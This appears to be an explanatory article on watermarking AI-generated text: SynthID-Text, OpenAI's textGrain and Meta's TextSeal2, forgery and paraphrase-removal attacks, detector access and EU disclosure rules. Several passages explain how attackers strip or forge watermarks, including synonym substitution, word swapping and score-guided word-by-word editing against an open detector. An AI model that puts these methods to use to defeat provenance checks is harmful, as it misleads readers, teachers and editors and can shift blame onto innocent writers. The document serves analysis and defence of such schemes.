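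Jovanović and colleagues added the parts of SynthID-Text one at a time to see which ones protect against forgery. They started from an earlier scheme with a shorter context, whose watermark the attacker could forge 82% of the time. Lengthening the context to four tokens cut this to 15%. Each added token multiplies the number of possible contexts by the vocabulary size, 32,000 in Llama 2, so the attacker sees any particular context far less often. Tournament sampling reduced the success rate to 9%, perhaps because the attacker assumed that the watermark favours all its preferred tokens equally. Repeated context masking reduced it to 4%, because some of the tokens the attacker studies then carry no watermark.

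More data partly offset these defences. With 90,000 answers instead of 30,000, the success rate rose to 15%. The Bayesian detector, which also learns what the watermarked model's own text looks like, reduced it to 5%.

Jovanović and colleagues also applied a statistical test to 2,000 attempted forgeries and, when they had enough text, could distinguish them from genuine watermarked text with high reliability. The test's false alarm rate matched the theoretical prediction. A provider could use such a test before accepting responsibility for a damaging text, although a single short message may not contain enough text.

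The ETH group had not adapted its attack to SynthID-Text and left open whether a tailored attack or a much larger budget would do better. *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) later reported far higher success with another attack. At the same false-positive rate, the detector accepted about 80% or more of the forgeries on creative-writing prompts, but 8% or fewer on book reports.

### Why one defence weakens the other

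A longer context makes the watermark harder to forge, because the forger has more patterns to learn, but easier to remove, because each edit spoils more of the mark. With a context of *H* tokens, a position survives only if *H* + 1 tokens stay the same. If an editor replaces 20% of the tokens at random, 64% of positions survive with a one-token context, 33% with four tokens, and 13% with eight. Jovanović and colleagues attribute most of SynthID-Text's weakness against paraphrase to its four-token context, and suspect that tournament sampling adds to it.

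*Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) tested both SynthID-Text and Unigram, a watermark that does not use context. Unigram favours the same secret list of tokens at every position, so changing a word affects only that word's score. Ng and colleagues made the same kinds of edits to 100 texts from each system. The table shows the share of the signal that remained, calculated from their average scores for watermarked, unwatermarked and edited text.

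| Edit | Unigram | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | 67% | 15% |
| Deleting words | 74% | 21% |
| Swapping words | 87% | 18% |

Ng and colleagues capped synonym substitution at 30%, which should leave 70% of the signal in a watermark that uses no context and 17% in one that uses a four-token context. The synonym figures are close to these predictions. Swapping the positions of words shows the effect of context most clearly. Unigram loses little of its signal because the words remain the same, but SynthID-Text loses more than four-fifths because their neighbours change.

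Ng and colleagues report that their attacks removed SynthID-Text from only 2% to 14% of texts. However, they counted a watermark as removed only when the detector's score fell below 0.5, and about half of unwatermarked texts score above that. The spread of the scores suggests that a detector with its threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate would miss roughly nine in ten of the texts edited with synonyms.

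Unigram resists editing better but is easier to forge, because an attacker who learns its one list can use it everywhere. SynthID-Text, with its four-token context, is harder to forge but less resistant to editing. There is a good case for this trade-off when a detector's verdict could be used to blame someone, because attributing a text to the wrong source is worse than leaving it unattributed.

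## Dependence on the provider, the key and the detector

A detector needs the right key to find a watermark, even in unedited text. Suppose Claude, Anthropic's model, writes an essay and a teacher runs it through a detector for Gemini. That detector computes g-values from Google's key, which had no influence on Claude's choice of words. The essay therefore scores near 0.5, as a human essay would, even if it carries a strong watermark under Anthropic's key.

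A teacher who wants to check for every provider's watermark has to run every provider's detector, and each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. If 20 detectors each wrongly flag 1% of texts and their errors are independent, at least one will flag about 18% of human-written essays. To bring the total back to 1%, each detector's false-positive rate must be about 0.05%. Watermarked text must then be about twice as long before its average score reaches the threshold.

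Keys also raise a privacy question. SynthID-Text as published puts no user information into the text, but a provider that gave each customer a different key could trace a text to a customer by checking which key matches. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no outside test can distinguish per-customer keys from a single shared key. Anthropic says that nothing in its watermark or key would let anyone recover information about a user, but outsiders currently cannot confirm this.

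### Models that carry no watermark

Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs coordination between companies and is hard to enforce on open models. SynthID-Text works in the software that draws the tokens and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave the watermark out. Christ, Gunn and colleagues proposed a watermark that alters the weights and can be detected from the output alone. They prove that it is unremovable under certain conditions, but the model's publisher must still choose to add it.

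For years, providers also had a commercial reason not to watermark text. When OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users in April 2023, nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't. Willison (2024), a software developer, quoted the survey on his blog and concluded that watermarking was ineffective and a competitive disadvantage, since a determined cheat could choose among several capable models without watermarks. A legal duty on all providers to watermark reduces the disadvantage, but a cheat can still use an open model.

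Post hoc detectors can complement a watermark because they work without providers' cooperation, but they have a poor record. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 because of low accuracy. Such detectors rely on differences between human and machine writing, and Dathathri and colleagues expect those differences to shrink as models improve.

The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) lists structural marking, metadata and logging as options for companies alongside watermarks and post hoc detectors, and describes limitations of each.

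### What the EU rules have changed

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way and ensure it is detectable as AI-generated. Systems launched before that date have a transition period. About 190 organisations, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that accepts watermarking as one way to comply and commits them to providing detection.

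The Code's signatories have agreed to mark text, but not on a common method. According to Nemecek and colleagues, each provider that watermarks uses its own scheme and keys, and there is no shared interface for detection. There is also no agreed test protocol and no body to accredit auditors, and the Code does not resolve any of these issues.

Companies have coordinated more on watermarks for images than for text. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that Google's SynthID Detector, a website for checking media files, recognises watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. OpenAI therefore uses Google's technology for its images but has built its own for text.

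### Anthropic's version of SynthID-Text

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would carry a version of SynthID-Text under Anthropic's own key. It added the watermark to comply with EU law but applies it worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region. Users can't switch it off. Anthropic lists 19 supported models, including several released before August. Claude's output also carries the watermark when customers buy access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, except for one old model. A detector that has only Google's key therefore can't detect the watermark in text that Claude produces on Google Cloud.

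Anthropic has not disclosed how strongly it applies the watermark, or whether it switches the watermark off for predictable tokens. It writes that the watermark "isn't applied" where an exact output is required. That could describe the ordinary effect of low entropy or a rule that skips those tokens. Nemecek and colleagues want providers to publish any entropy cutoff and the share of output below it, since code falls under the same legal duty as prose.

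Within a week of the announcement, a tool advertised as removing Claude's watermark had collected more than 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Nobody had published evidence that it worked, and the public had no detector to test it with.

### OpenAI's textGrain

OpenAI announced a different scheme, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. The watermark is on by default only for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, with a rollout over several weeks, so most ChatGPT text outside the EU is unmarked. Developers anywhere can turn it on for selected models.

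textGrain uses the key to divide the vocabulary into blocks and to favour some blocks at each step. It limits the key's influence to a set fraction of the entropy and leaves the remaining choice to fresh randomness. Repeated answers to one prompt therefore stay more varied than they would if the key determined every token.

OpenAI's text watermark has limits similar to SynthID-Text's. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's detector, at a target false-positive rate of 1%, found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. Rates for mathematics were "substantially lower". In OpenAI's editing test on 400-token passages, detection fell from 92% to 66% when 10% of the words changed, and to 17% when 25% changed.

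If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, those rates imply that about 73% of the signal survived the lighter edit and 37% survived the heavier one. For a watermark with a four-token context, like SynthID-Text's, randomly replacing 10% of tokens would leave 59% of the signal, and replacing 25% would leave 24%. textGrain may therefore resist this kind of editing somewhat better. The comparison is rough because a word can contain several tokens and some passages carry a stronger mark than others.

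OpenAI says that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches it tested, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo found no figures for that comparison in the documents OpenAI released. *TextSeal2*, a paper from Meta by Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), compares the two schemes on the same 9-billion-parameter model and the same questions. With both adjusted to give equally varied answers and the false-positive rate set at 0.1%, each scheme detected 89% of 200-token answers. This result supports OpenAI's claim that textGrain matched SynthID-Text, but not that it exceeded it.

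The results changed when Meta added speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model accepts them or substitutes its own. The substitutes complicate watermarking because they must come from a different set of probabilities. Dathathri and colleagues had proposed one method that preserves detection but may slow the model down, and another that preserves speed but may weaken detection. In Meta's speed-preserving setup, SynthID-Text detected only 50% of the answers and textGrain 67%. OpenAI's own method for textGrain reached 84%, but the model produced about 5% fewer tokens per round.

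Meta's new scheme, TextSeal2, came first with 89%, but Meta designed the test, so someone without a competing product needs to confirm the ranking. The drop from 89% to 50% matters regardless of the ranking, because speculative decoding is part of how a company serves its model, and a user cannot see whether it has weakened the watermark.

textGrain may also have a weakness on edited text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, model a text in which only some positions still carry the watermark after editing. They prove that when such a text is also predictable, detecting textGrain requires a larger share of surviving positions than detecting Gumbel sampling does. This is because textGrain's key chooses among a small, fixed number of options at each step, and the disadvantage shrinks if that number grows with the length of the text. Their proof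 concerns very long texts and compares textGrain with Gumbel sampling, so it doesn't settle whether textGrain or SynthID-Text is easier to detect on an edited page.

### What a hit or a miss shows

A hit is evidence that the model helped produce the text, but it doesn't identify the author. If a journalist writes an article in French and asks Claude to translate it, the English version carries Claude's watermark because Claude chose every English word. Summaries and heavily edited drafts can carry it too. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". UNU's *Provenance, Not Proof* therefore describes Anthropic's policy as narrower than the press coverage suggested.

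A post hoc detector can mistake the limited vocabulary of people writing in a second language for a sign of AI text. A watermark detector does not measure style, so it should not make this error. But these writers may rely more on AI to correct their prose, and heavy correction can leave a watermark in a text whose ideas and argument are their own. OpenAI raised this concern in 2024 when it explained why it was holding back an earlier watermark.

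If the detector finds no watermark, a person may have written the text, or it may have come from another company's model or an older model without the watermark. The text may also be too short or too heavily edited for the watermark to be detected.

Suppose a newspaper receives 10,000 opinion pieces. One watermarked model wrote 100 of them, other AI models wrote 900, and people wrote the remaining 9,000 without AI. The detector catches 80% of the watermarked pieces and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

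| Writer | Pieces | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked model | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Other AI models | 900 | 9 | 891 |
| People | 9,000 | 90 | 8,910 |
| Total | 10,000 | 179 | 9,821 |

An editor who rejected every flagged piece as machine-written would wrongly accuse 90 people, half of those flagged. A piece that passed the detector is only slightly more likely to be human than a submission picked at random, because AI wrote 9.3% of the unflagged pieces and 10% of all submissions.

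A false-positive rate of 0.1% would cut the number of people wrongly flagged to nine. If detection fell to 60% as a result, people would have written about 13% of the flagged pieces. The editor would still need other evidence before accusing anyone, such as drafts or a conversation with the writer.

Dathathri and colleagues likewise write that "no text detection method is foolproof" and that different methods can work together. On the SynthID Detector website, Google writes, "This is not a general AI detector," and advises collecting more than one piece of evidence before making a decision.

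### An exact test or a trained detector

The newspaper example assumes that the editor knows the false-positive rate. In May 2026, Sander and colleagues objected in their TextSeal paper that SynthID-Text's trained Bayesian detector offers no guaranteed false-positive rate and depends on its training data. TextSeal uses a score whose distribution on unwatermarked text can be derived mathematically, so its operator can choose a false-positive rate and calculate the threshold without collecting human writing.

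Estimating a very low false positive rate takes many texts. If a detector flags none of 3,000 human texts, the result shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.1%. Supporting a claim of one in a million would take about three million human texts with no false positives. Those texts would also have to resemble the ones that people later submit.

The trained detector can extract more evidence from the same text because it learns how much each tournament layer carries. Dathathri and colleagues developed a version to recover some of the detection performance lost in fast speculative decoding. In the ETH tests, the trained detector also made forgery harder.

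The published Bayesian detector scores a text from its g-values, which behave like coin tosses when the text has no watermark. A provider could therefore set the threshold by running the trained detector on millions of simulated sequences of coin tosses. Poor training data would then make the detector miss more watermarked text but would not raise the false-positive rate. The detector would have to count repeated phrases only once, as an exact test must.

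Neither approach gives a guarantee for human writing that the model has edited, because such text is partly watermarked. Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for this kind of text.

### Who can check a text

In October 2026, Google opened the SynthID Detector to anyone who signs in. In *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, Kohli (2026) presented it as a way to identify "online content" made with tools from Google or its partners. The site accepts 20 file formats, all for images, video or audio, so users can't use it to check a paragraph for Gemini's watermark. They can't use Google's open-source code for this either, because it works with the developer's own key and Google keeps Gemini's key secret.

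| Provider | Watermarked text | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini | No public tool |
| Anthropic | Supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations and selected business customers, in a private preview |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU; optional for developers worldwide | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Anthropic promised in August to offer a detection interface soon. Eligible organisations now include regulators, law enforcement, news media, fact-checkers and educational institutions, and Anthropic plans to widen access. OpenAI decides on applications case by case. Its detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, and OpenAI justifies the restriction by citing "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives".

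Under these rules, a university may be able to run a student's essay through Anthropic's detector while the student cannot. Nemecek and colleagues object that if a detector wrongly attributes someone's text to a model, that person can challenge the result only through the provider. They call for published error rates and a way to dispute attributions that doesn't depend solely on the provider.

### Why open detectors also help attackers

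Opening a detector to everyone would help the student, but it would also help people who want to remove or forge the watermark. An attacker who can see the score can change one word, keep the change if the score falls, and repeat. In SynthID-Text, each replacement redraws the bits at up to five positions, so the attacker can search for the few changes that lower the score the most. To forge a watermark, the attacker keeps the changes that raise the score.

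A detector that answers only yes or no reveals much less, but the attacker still learns when to stop editing. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) measured these attacks at different levels of access and found the same ordering, with scores and p-values enabling the strong attacks. It calls public detection "a real but bounded liability", since attackers can already remove or forge watermarks without a detector if they accept more damage to the text. Query limits would slow the word-by-word search, and Google already limits daily use of its media detector and bans automated bulk checks.

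Publishing SynthID-Text's key would be far riskier than offering a yes-or-no detection service, because anyone with the key could compute the g-values and choose words that score highly without querying the provider. *DHMark* (2026) points out that if the public test also lets an attacker construct watermarked text, a positive result no longer proves where the text came from.

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* proposes a compromise in which the provider divides the watermark between two keys and publishes one. Anyone can then run a weaker test with the public key, and other companies can build it into their own detectors. TextSeal2 supports the same arrangement. A forger could use the public key to pass the public test, but the forged text would lack the private part of the watermark. Only the provider could discover that, so a person falsely linked to a model would still need the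 provider's help to prove the forgery.
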